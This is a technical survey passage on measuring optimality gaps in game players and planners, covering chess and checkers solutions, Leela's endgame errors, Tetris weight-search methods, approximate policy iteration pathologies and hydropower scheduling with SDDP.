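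## Checkers, Othello and chess endgames: learned players measured against exact solutions

For some board games, computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position, or from enough positions to determine the result from the start of the game. Researchers can then measure a learned player's optimality gap directly by comparing its moves with the exact solution and counting its mistakes.

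### Building an endgame table

An endgame table lists the perfect-play result of every chess position with a given set of pieces. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which is backward recursion from finished games. Bellman proposed the method for chess and checkers in 1965.

The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards one ply (a move by one player) at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if any move leads to a position where the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to one where the opponent wins. Suppose Black has only two legal moves and White can give mate after either one. Black then loses in two plies, and White can win in three from any position with a move that leads there. When the program can mark no more positions, the unmarked ones are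 draws. This procedure solves the Bellman equation for two players with opposite aims and no chance or discounting.

Captures and promotions lead into other tables, so builders finish the endings with fewer pieces first and, among those with the same number of pieces, the ones with fewer pawns. Because the board can be rotated and reflected, a table without pawns can store one position in place of up to eight. But each extra piece can stand on about sixty squares, and the totals below grow faster still because they cover every combination of pieces. The storage figures are for Syzygy, a widely used compressed format.

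| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Growth | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 340 times | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 times | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146 times | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 times | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,200 trillion | 90 times | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Complete tables stop at seven pieces. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that the free chess website Lichess released part of the eight-piece set in February 2026. The released part covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already in the tables, so the builders could skip the rest of the eight-piece set. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the new tables take up 63 TiB and hold 1.3 percent of eight-piece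 positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

Lichess considers the full eight-piece set "not on the horizon", but a contributor to the chess-programming forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* guesses that someone will eventually build it. He estimates that it would need one to two petabytes of storage.

In chess, a player can also claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so a complete state includes a move counter as well as the board. Some endgame tables ignore this rule. IRLchess cites an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win, which would be a draw in a real game.

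### How checkers was solved from both ends

Checkers starts with 24 pieces and has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

The team used retrograde analysis to build a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and compressed it into 237 gigabytes. The eight-piece part took seven years, from 1989 to 1996. By 2001, faster computers could repeat that work in a month. They completed the ten-piece table in 2005.

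A forward search from the opening then had to reach the table. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and most lines of play soon reach the table. The search could also skip most moves, because a proof that Black can at least draw must answer every White move but needs only one good enough Black move in each position. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, uses this by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions searched from b^d to about b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available and d is the depth. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

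Estimates helped direct the search. The program first treated every position with a large estimated advantage as a win and completed a proof on that assumption. It then repeatedly raised the threshold for a win and repaired the proof, until the proof no longer relied on any estimates. A bad estimate could waste computing time but couldn't make the result wrong.

The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. Those positions and the ones in the table together make up fewer than one in three million of the positions in checkers. Neither method would have been practical alone, because a full table needs 5 × 10^20 entries, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that forward search alone would visit about 10^21 positions even on assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic.

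Checkers is therefore weakly solved, meaning that a known strategy secures the correct result from the starting position. A strongly solved game has a known result for every position. In an ultra-weakly solved game, the result from the starting position is known, but not a strategy for achieving it.

### Othello

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) weakly solved Othello, showing that perfect play also leads to a draw. Othello has about 10^28 positions, but each game ends after at most 60 disc placements, so a forward search can reach the end without a stored table. Takizawa chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. He then confirmed all 2,587 predictions by using Edax, an existing Othello program, to solve 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one in several billion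 of the game's total.

Much of the computing time went to positions that Edax rated as clearly won or lost, some of which took very long to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation has systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, so its optimality gap there is zero. But if its opponent blunders into a lost position, the program may only draw, which is an optimality gap from that position. The checkers proof has the same limitation. Takizawa proposes the name "semi-strong solving" for the harder goal of always playing the best move.

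The games solved since then include the smallest version of Tak, a much smaller board game. *The 3×3 Solution to the Game of Tak* (Marrow, 2025) completed an earlier proof that the first player wins. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Takizawa thinks that solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### How AlphaZero-style programs learn and search

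Most learned players that researchers have compared with exact tables follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero starts from random play and learns only by playing against itself.

Its neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the best one. The value output estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

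To choose a move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which in AlphaZero consists of several hundred simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches one it has not evaluated. Q is the average value of the positions the search has so far found after that move. U is a bonus proportional to

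P / (1 + N),

where P is the move's probability from the policy output and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages the result into the Q of every move along the path. When the simulations are finished, it plays the move it has tried most often. The policy output has most influence early on. As N grows, U shrinks and the value estimates decide.

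After each game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)^2 − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over the legal moves, where π is the share of the search that went to a move and p is the probability the network gave it. The network thus learns to predict what the search will choose, and a better network then makes the next search better. Since z comes from the program's own games, the value output is least reliable in positions those games seldom reach.

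### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

An early comparison of this kind involved awari, an African board game. After Romein and Bal solved it in 2002, they checked the moves that two leading programs had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad and found that more than 80 percent were correct.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. They took nine types of three- and four-piece ending and used nearly every position in which the choice of move could change the result. Leela played one move from each position. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection* (2021), also includes 830,716 positions from one five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen).

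The table gives the percentage of mistakes for the strongest network they tried, which dates from May 2021. Current networks may do better.

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy output only) | 0.009 | 0.23 | 1.86 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.086 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |

With 1,600 simulations, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. Going from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut mistakes by a factor of eight with four pieces, but only by a factor of three with five. One five-piece ending isn't enough to establish a trend, especially since Haque chose it partly because it is hard.

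Training mattered more than search. A network from early in training erred in 10 percent of four-piece positions without search and in 0.39 percent with 1,600 simulations. The strong network erred in less than 0.39 percent without search.

These figures are for single moves, and small error rates add up over a game. If each move of a fifty-move ending independently had the five-piece error rate, the network alone would make at least one mistake in about 61 percent of endings, and the 1,600-simulation version would in 1.4 percent. This is only an illustration, because real positions differ in difficulty and their errors are not independent.

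### Which positions go wrong

The network alone did worst in rare kinds of position. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many plies they were from mate, and the groups with few positions had the highest error rates, including some only a few plies from mate. In king and queen against king and rook, where only about 3 percent of the test positions were draws, the network erred in 2 percent of the draws and 0.15 percent of the wins. Rare positions probably had higher error rates because they seldom came up in training, but the team had not counted how often they did.

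Search corrected most of these errors, particularly near the end of the game. But Leela found a winning move without search even in the longest win of the five-piece ending, 131 plies from mate.

Sometimes search made the move worse. In one position each side has a king and a pawn, and advancing White's pawn wins. The policy output favours this move, but the value output rates a king move that only draws slightly higher. In the winning line both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The network rates the early positions of this line as close to a draw. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela plays the king move. The search finds the win after about 2,200 simulations, and Leela plays the pawn move from 2,700. In a five-piece position in the thesis, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, a drawing move with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move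 again beyond that.

Q is an average, which helps explain this. If a move wins through only one continuation and the network underrates that continuation, the other lines pull the average down until the search concentrates on the right one. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position in which Leela missed a forced mate after searching more than a million positions, although alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once. In a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced mate after searching 60 million positions, having spent 92.5 percent of the search on a different first move. Both positions are unusual, so they don't show how often this happens in games.

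Even a player with no optimality gap can have a prediction gap, because its value output can be wrong when its moves are right. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and checked its value output in every legal position. With search, the program played optimally, but many of its values were wrong, mostly in positions it had seldom or never visited. It sometimes predicted a loss with high confidence in a won position.

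### Playing without search

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading engine that combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47 percent of winning positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, while Leela erred in 1.32 percent of winning positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones. Searching 400 positions per move greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endings tested this way.

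The comparison between the engines is less certain. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850. Stockfish reduces its strength by mixing in weaker moves, so the setting may have caused some of its errors. Leela's results also depend on the network. In king and queen against king, the easiest ending, Leela made 173 mistakes in this test and none in Haque's.

Some of Stockfish's mistakes look strange to a chess player. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, White could capture the pawn in 87 percent of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5 percent of those it played correctly.

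A network can make these errors and still beat most people. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a version of Leela using only its policy output reached a rating above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

### Thrown-away wins and delayed wins

Haque and colleagues counted a move that wins more slowly as correct, which is reasonable for a single move because the player can still win. But a player who keeps making such moves may never win. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a won position in which an engine without the larger tables shuffles its pieces for a hundred moves.

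How much a delay matters depends on the reward. If a win is worth 1 whenever it comes, one delaying move makes no difference. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win that comes ten moves later is worth about 10 percent less. Under the fifty-move rule, enough delay turns the win into a draw. A player using a table that records only wins, draws and losses could keep choosing moves that preserve the win without ever finishing the game, so most tables also store a distance, such as the number of moves to mate or to the next capture.

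*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested whether players could finish won games. One of its networks used hand-derived rules to play king and rook against king, an ending in which mate takes at most 16 moves. It mated one particular strong defender from 61.79 percent of positions, but could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.66 percent. A version that read the exact distance to mate from a table succeeded every time.

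Testing against a single defender thus hid most of the network's weaknesses, a problem that recurs on a larger scale with Go programs.

Exact tables also cover only the last part of a chess game, and perfect play there adds little to a strong engine's results. In a test posted in *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish without tables played 50,000 games against Stockfish with six-piece tables and scored 49.82 percent, too close to even to show a difference. Engines probably lose more through mistakes in the opening and middlegame, but nobody can measure the optimality gap there because perfect play is unknown.

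## Tetris: value approximation against direct policy search

Researchers have measured optimality gaps exactly in chess endings, but they can't do so in Tetris because nobody has solved it. Since the 1990s, however, they have tried many planning methods on the game, often using the same features to describe the board. When two programs use the same features and one clears almost a hundred times as many lines, the difference comes from how each method chose its weights.

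### Tetris as a planning problem

The standard Tetris board has 10 columns and 20 rows. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time, and the player chooses a column and a rotation for each. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Each of the 200 cells is full or empty, which gives about 2^200 boards, or 1.6 × 10^60. Finding the best placements is NP-hard even if the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance.

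The state is the board plus the falling piece, an action is one of at most 32 placements, and the reward is the number of lines cleared. There is no discounting, because every game ends. Some sequences of pieces end it however well the player places them, and a random supply of pieces eventually produces one. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, writes the Bellman equation for a board b as

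V(b) = average over the seven pieces of max over placements of [ lines cleared + V(b′) ],

where b′ is the board after the placement.

Since no table can hold 2^200 values, programs estimate V from a few features of the board. Bertsekas and Ioffe introduced a set of 21 in 1996: the ten column heights, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes (empty cells with a full cell somewhere above them). The estimate is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, so a planner must find 22 numbers.

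### Matching the rules

Small changes in the rules of Tetris can greatly alter a program's score. In the original game, a piece appears inside the board and needs room to move. Most researchers use a simplified version in which the piece stays above the board until the program chooses a placement. Pierre Dellacherie's hand-tuned program cleared about 660,000 lines under the original rules. In *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, Thiery and Scherrer (2009) found that it cleared 5.2 million under the simplified rules.

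Board height matters as much. One of Thiery and Scherrer's programs cleared 35 million lines on a 20-row board and 910,000 on a 16-row board, a factor of about 2.5 per row. Scores also vary so much from game to game that an average over 30 games is uncertain by 37 percent either way.

These differences have distorted some comparisons. *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2011) compares scores of 3,000 to 6,000 for methods based mainly on fitted values with 600,000 to 900,000 for random search. The 900,000 figure appears to be Thiery and Scherrer's result on 16 rows, obtained with better features. When the features, rules and board are the same, random search scores 100,000 to 350,000, and the gap is still large.

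### Fitting the values

The first attempt, by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, used only the maximum height and the number of holes and cleared about 30 lines on a 16-row board. Bertsekas and Ioffe then used their larger feature set with a form of approximate policy iteration. In the evaluation step of each iteration, the program plays a batch of games with its current policy and fits the weights so that the weighted sum predicts how many more lines the policy will clear. In the improvement step, it switches to the greedy policy for the new weights. In their version, λ-policy iteration, the setting λ controls how far each update relies on the scores observed in the games rather than on the previous estimates.

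They reached about 3,200 lines on a 19-row board. Performance peaked after a few rounds and then fell, and they had "no explanation for this intriguing phenomenon". Scherrer repeated the experiment on 20 rows, and the scores settled at around 4,000 lines. He could reproduce the fall by computing the value of a finished game from the features of its last board instead of setting it to zero. This made the weights diverge, so he suspects that a programming detail caused the original fall.

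Other value-based methods with the same or similar features did no better. Least-squares policy iteration cleared 1,000 to 3,000 lines, and a method based on linear programming cleared somewhat over 4,000.

### Searching over the weights directly

In 2006 Szita and Lőrincz kept the 21 features but stopped asking the weighted sum to predict anything. They treated the weights as the settings of a policy and looked for those that scored best in play. Their cross-entropy method works as follows:

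1. Draw 100 sets of weights at random from a normal distribution, which at first has mean 0 and variance 100 for every weight.
2. Play one game with each set and keep the ten that score highest.
3. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the ten survivors, add some extra variance, and repeat.

Their best program cleared about 350,000 lines. The λ-policy iteration program used the same features, rules and board but cleared about one percent of that. Since weights that clear 350,000 lines exist for these features, the λ-policy iteration program's optimality gap is at least 346,000 lines, and the limitations of the features explain none of the difference between the two programs.

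Dropping the value function was not enough to produce high scores. Szita and Lőrincz had run each experiment only once, so Thiery and Scherrer repeated each one ten times. With constant extra variance, every run reached between 100,000 and 200,000 lines. Without extra variance, the distribution narrowed too early and the runs reached between 100 and 3,000 lines, no better than the value-based methods. Kakade had also adjusted a policy's weights directly in 2002, following the gradient of the score, and reached only 6,800 lines.

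Thiery and Scherrer then switched to Dellacherie's six features, which include the height at which the piece lands, the number of switches between full and empty cells along rows and columns, and the depth of narrow wells. With weights found by the cross-entropy method, the controller cleared 17 million lines, about three times as many as with Dellacherie's own weights. Adding two more features, the depth of holes and the number of rows with holes, raised this to 35 million. Each run took about a month because the games were so long.

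### Approximate dynamic programming catches up

In 2013 Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, matched these results with a method called classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI). It starts from a large sample of boards. On each one it simulates every placement, continues with the current policy for a few more pieces and adds the estimated value of the board it reaches, which gives an estimate Q for each placement. It then searches for policy weights that minimise the total of

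(highest Q on the board) − (Q of the placement the policy chooses).

An error in Q therefore matters only if it changes which placement the policy picks. CBMPI still fits a value function, but uses it only to estimate the return after each short simulation ends.

The table shows average lines cleared under the simplified rules. The nine newer features are Dellacherie's six, Thiery and Scherrer's two, and a measure of how varied the surface is.

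| Rows | Features | λ-policy iteration | Cross-entropy | CBMPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 older | 350 | 500 | about 500 |
| 10 | 9 newer | 400 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 21 older | 2,500–4,000 | 100,000–350,000 | – |
| 20 | 9 newer | at most 2,500 | 20 million | 20 million |

On the small board with the older features, fitting values lowers the score by only about a third. The difference is huge on the large board, probably because a flawed ranking has more chances to lead to bad moves in a longer game. The newer features raised the cross-entropy method's score on 20 rows about a hundredfold but did not improve λ-policy iteration's. Gabillon and colleagues concluded that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions.

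This remains a conjecture. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, pointed out that policy iteration's failure to find a good value function does not show that other algorithms would fail too. CBMPI itself cleared 4,300 lines on the small board with a value function, but only 3,400 without one.

CBMPI needed 256 million simulated moves on the large board, against 1.7 billion for the cross-entropy method. However, CBMPI's sample of boards came from games played by Thiery and Scherrer's program, so it depended on an earlier search whose computation the comparison leaves out. Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris*, also report that CBMPI's results varied more between runs. They think this is why its best program, at 51 million lines, beat the best one from cross-entropy, at 36 million, although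 the two methods' averages were about equal.

Algorta and Şimşek's 2019 survey, *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, still lists 51 million lines as the highest score for a program given only the current piece. In 2005 a program cleared 480 million lines, but that score isn't comparable because the program was also given the next piece. Algorta and Şimşek judge that expert humans without time pressure play far better than any of these programs, but they give no human scores, so the optimality gap of the 51-million-line program is unknown.

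### Why accurate values can give bad moves

A greedy policy depends only on how the estimates rank the placements. Suppose two placements lead to boards worth 4,000 and 3,990 lines. With estimates of 3,980 and 4,010, which are within about half a percent of the truth, the policy chooses the worse placement, but it would choose the better one with estimates of 1,000 and 990, even though these are far too low.

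In Tetris, the differences in value between placements are small compared with the values themselves, because most of a good board's value comes from play long after the current pile has gone. Least-squares fitting minimises the overall error in the predicted values, so it may not preserve the small differences that decide the move. In Scherrer's experiment, for example, the initial weights gave every board a negative value, which is impossible for a count of lines, but the resulting policy cleared about 30 lines. After the first rounds of fitting, the score fell to zero, and it took around ten rounds to start improving.

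Ranking placements, however, needs only rough weights. Algorta and Şimşek report that a piece typically has 17 possible placements. Discarding every placement that is worse than another on some feature and better on none leaves three. A stronger test that also uses the features' order of importance typically leaves one. Getting the signs and order of the weights right therefore determines most of a method's choices, even if its value estimates are inaccurate.

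### Policies that oscillate

Approximate policy iteration has another weakness, even when the fit is perfect on every state the program visits. Bertsekas illustrates it with a two-state problem. In a simplified version that uses rewards instead of costs, a planner in room A can stay and earn 1, or leave for room B and earn nothing. From B it always returns to A, again earning nothing. With a discount factor g of 0.9, staying in A forever is the best policy and is worth 10.

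The value function has a single weight w and assigns a value of w to state A and 2w to state B. The planner starts in A and fits w to the states its current policy visits.

| Current policy | Fitted w | Estimate for staying | Estimate for leaving | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Stay |
| Stay | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Leave |

The planner alternates forever between the best policy and one that earns nothing. While it stays in room A, it never visits room B, so it doesn't correct its estimate that B is worth 20, when B is actually worth 9. When it goes to B, the estimate falls sharply and staying in A looks better again.

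If the planner changes w only slightly after each step, w settles near 1.11, where the two estimates are equal, but the policy keeps switching. Someone watching only the weights would conclude that learning had finished. Bertsekas (2018) calls this behaviour "chattering" in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He warns that the policies in the cycle need not be good, and that there is often no way to compare them with the best policy.

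Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example in which the planner always settles on the worse of two policies. The planner chooses once between two paths. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The value function has to give the first state of each path the same value as the second state of the other.

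- **After going left**, the planner has learned that the second state on the left is worth −1. It gives the first state on the right the same value, so it goes left again.
- **After going right**, it has learned that the second state on the right is worth 3. It gives the first state on the left the same value, and since the first state on the right is worth only 2, it switches to the left.

Bertsekas shows that merging states in this way leads to a stable policy if the planner gives the merged states fixed weights. In Young and Sutton's example, the weights depend on how often the current policy visits each state, so they change whenever the policy does. Training on a fixed set of states may help, but the result then depends on the choice of states. Gabillon and colleagues trained CBMPI this way, and its scores improved considerably when they spread the sample evenly over boards of different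 heights.

It is unclear how much oscillation contributed to the poor Tetris scores. The average score in Scherrer's corrected runs levelled off without falling sharply as it had in 1996, but a steady average could hide switching between policies of similar quality.

### The bound for repeated approximation

The one-step bound from earlier, 2ge / (1 − g), limits the loss from acting greedily on one set of estimates. Policy iteration repeats the step many times. Suppose each evaluation of the current policy is wrong by at most e in every state, and let L be the current policy's loss compared with the best one. With exact values, one round of improvement would reduce the loss to gL or less. The errors can add up to 2ge / (1 − g). After many rounds, the loss therefore settles at or below the L that satisfies L = gL + 2ge / (1 − g), which is

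2ge / (1 − g)^2.

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 198. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound excludes no policy. Bertsekas notes that if the policies converge, the bound is multiplied by 1 − g, which reduces it to 1.98 here. He also reports that both bounds are often conservative and that most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds.

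The bound also requires e to cover states the policy never visits. In the two-room example, the fit is exact in every state the planner visits, but e is 11 because the planner values room B at 20 instead of 9.

For Tetris, where g = 1, the formula divides by zero. Scherrer derived a substitute bound that relies on every game ending. It multiplies the fitting error by at least roughly the square of the longest average game, counted in pieces, that any policy can achieve. Clearing 51 million lines takes about 127 million pieces, so the multiplier is 10^16 or more.

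### Delusional bias

Q-learning can suffer from a related problem, which *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls delusional bias. Each update assumes that the planner will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. But the planner acts greedily on a function with limited flexibility, and there may be no setting of its weights that produces all the assumed actions together.

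The example has four stations in a row, and at each one the planner can continue or exit. Continuing leads to the next station or, from the last one, ends the episode with a reward of 2. Exiting ends the episode with no reward, except at station 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10 percent chance of leading to station 4 instead of ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted, so the best policy is to continue at every station, which is worth 2. The value function has two weights, u and v.

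| Station | Value of continuing | Value of exiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8u | v |
| 2 | 0.8u | 0 |
| 3 | −u | 0 |
| 4 | −u | v |

The planner continues at station 2 only if u is positive and at station 3 only if u is negative, so it cannot do both. The best policy it can express exits at station 1 and continues at station 4 if it gets there. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and setting u = −2 and v = 0.5 achieves it.

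Q-learning does not find these weights. The payment at station 4 pushes u down, which raises the value of continuing at station 3. The update for station 2 then uses that higher value as its target and pushes u back up. When half its training actions are chosen at random, the planner ends with u ≈ −0.235 and v ≈ 0.279. At station 4, its estimated value is 0.235 for continuing and 0.279 for exiting, so it exits and misses the payment of 2, and its policy is worth 0.3.

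The gap between the assumed and the executed policy comes from the learning algorithm. The algorithm computes its updates as if the planner could continue at both stations 2 and 3, which the executed policy cannot do. This gap is separate from the overestimation caused by noise, and more data does not remove it. A more flexible function could solve this example, but Lu and colleagues prove that any function of limited capacity has some set of choices it cannot represent together. They also construct a problem in which training with no discounting gives a worse policy than training on immediate rewards alone, even when the policies are scored on total undiscounted reward.

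The cross-entropy method avoids the bias because it scores each set of weights by playing with it, so the policy it evaluates is the one it would execute. Lu and colleagues' remedy keeps the value updates. For each action in each state, the planner stores several values, each labelled with every set of weights that would produce all the choices behind it. When it combines two values, it keeps only the sets of weights that appear in both labels, and it discards the result if none are left. At station 2, it discards the high value that depends on continuing at both stations, because no set of weights produces both choices. Lu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy the function can express.

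The planner needs a table entry for every state, so the curse of dimensionality remains. The time per round is polynomial in the number of states, but for a weighted sum the exponent in the bound can be as high as twice the number of weights. With 21 weights and 1,000 states, the bound can reach 1,000^42, or 10^126, steps. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer considered the method too complex for immediate use on interesting problems.

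Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, developed versions for neural networks that need less computation. One adds a penalty during training when the target values rely on choices the network cannot make together. Another trains several networks in parallel, each using different assumptions about future actions, and searches among them.

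## Hydropower scheduling: plans that the power grid cannot carry out

Tetris programs plan with the exact rules of the game and approximate only the values. Operators of large hydropower systems have to approximate the values and also simplify the rules. They calculate what stored water is worth using a reduced model of the power system, then use the result to run the real system. Researchers have measured how much more it costs to run the real system this way than the plan predicts.

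### Using water now or later

Hydro plants need no fuel, but water released this month is not available next month. *Ensuring Reserve Deployment in Hydrothermal Power Systems Planning* (Brigatto, 2016) describes the operator's dilemma. If the operator releases a lot of water and little rain follows, expensive thermal plants have to meet the demand. Holding water back before heavy rain makes the reservoirs overflow, which wastes water and can cause floods. The plants also depend on each other, because the water one releases flows into the next reservoir downstream.

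The state therefore includes the level of every reservoir. The action is how much each plant generates, and the planner minimises the cost of fuel and power cuts instead of maximising a reward. With ten possible levels per reservoir, a system of 39 reservoirs has 10^39 states, too many to store in a table.

Forward recursion also fails because there are too many possible inflow sequences. With three possible inflows per month, a five-year plan has 3^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^28. According to *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants* (Füllner and Rebennack, 2025), a standard method that branches over every inflow can handle at most four or five time steps.

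### Stochastic dual dynamic programming

Pereira and Pinto (1991), in *Multi-stage stochastic optimization applied to energy planning*, scheduled a 39-reservoir system without dividing the storage levels into a grid. According to Füllner and Rebennack, they were looking for a more efficient way to run the Brazilian power system. Their method, stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP), estimates the future cost function, which gives the expected cost from next month onwards for any amount of stored water. It represents this function as the highest of a set of straight lines, or flat surfaces when there are several reservoirs. These are called cuts, and each round of the method adds more of them:

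1. **Forward pass.** The planner draws a random sequence of inflows. Month by month, it chooses the releases that minimise this month's cost plus the future cost that the current cuts give, and it records the storage levels it reaches.
2. **Backward pass.** Starting from the last month, the planner returns to each recorded level and solves that month's problem for every possible inflow. It averages the costs, and also the saving that one more unit of water would bring. The average cost and the average saving give the height and slope of a new cut for the month before.
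3. **Bounds.** The cuts never lie above the true future cost, so the cost that the planner predicts is a lower bound on the best achievable cost. The average cost of many forward passes estimates what the current policy costs, which is an upper bound. The planner stops when the two are close enough.

The water value is the saving from one more unit of water. Operators treat it like a fuel price and release water when this value is lower than the cost of running another thermal plant.

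Suppose a town needs 10 units of energy in each of two months. Its reservoir starts with 10 units, and in month 2 it receives either 4 more or none, with equal probability. A cheap thermal plant can supply up to 5 units a month at 20 per unit, and an expensive one can supply the rest at 100 per unit. In the table, v is the water stored for month 2.

| Round | v | Predicted cost (lower bound) | Expected cost in fact | New cut |
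|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 − 100v |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 360 − 60v |
| 3 | 5 | 160 | 160 | None needed |

In round 1 there are no cuts, so the planner treats the future as free and uses all the water immediately. Month 2 then costs 600 if dry and 200 if wet, for an average of 400. Another unit of water would save 100 in either case, which gives the first cut. In round 2 the planner stores 4 units, because the first cut puts the future cost at zero at that level. The true cost is 120, and the second cut corrects the estimate. In round 3 the two bounds meet, which proves that storing 5 units is optimal, although the planner has computed cuts at only two storage levels.

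Füllner and Rebennack caution that SDDP can take too long to converge on large problems, although it is sometimes said to break the curse of dimensionality. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (Ju and Lan, 2023) presents a variant that makes each round up to 10 to 100 times faster on inventory and hydropower problems. Its stopping rule, however, uses a net of points spread over all the storage levels the system can reach. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of reservoirs, so the curse can return in the worst case.

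### What planners simplify

SDDP needs the future cost function to be convex, which here means that each extra unit of stored water saves no more than the one before. A straight line that touches a convex function at one point stays on or below it everywhere. If the function is not convex, a cut can rise above the true cost at other storage levels, so the planner may reject good decisions and its lower bound is no longer valid.

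Real power systems are not convex. For example, a plant produces more power from the same flow when the water behind its dam is higher. *Long-term Hydrothermal Bid-based Market Simulator* (2024) avoids this non-convexity by making output depend on flow alone. Environmental rules can also be non-convex, if they change how much water a plant must release once its reservoir falls below a set level. Bueno, Diniz and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning*, tried two ways of including such rules and found that the water values depended strongly on the penalty they chose for breaking the rules.

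Planners also simplify to keep the problem small. Pietrafesa (2015) describes how Newave, Brazil's official planning program, merged all the hydro plants in a region into a single equivalent reservoir.

The power grid is another obstacle. The equations for alternating current are non-convex because they multiply the voltages at the two ends of each line, so planners compute water values with a simpler grid model. Each month, the operator uses those values with a detailed grid model to choose how much water to release, then repeats the process the next month from the resulting storage levels.

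### Planning with one model and operating with another

*On the cost and side effects of time inconsistency* (Brigatto, Street and Valladão, 2016) calls a policy time-consistent if the operator will carry out the decisions planned for later. It defines the time-inconsistency gap, a prediction gap measured in money, as the average cost of operating with the detailed model, using water values from the simplified one, minus the average cost that the simplified model predicted.

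The measurement used a triangular grid with three buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. A hydro plant is at bus 1 and a cheap thermal plant is at bus 2. Bus 3 has an expensive thermal plant and the customers, who need 100 megawatts (MW). The line from bus 2 to bus 3 can carry 65 MW, and the line between buses 1 and 2 can carry 25 MW.

The simplest planning model treats electricity like freight that the operator can send by any route with room. In this model, the cheap plant could send 65 MW directly and 25 MW through bus 1. With those 90 MW, 10 MW of hydro would be enough to keep the expensive plant off.

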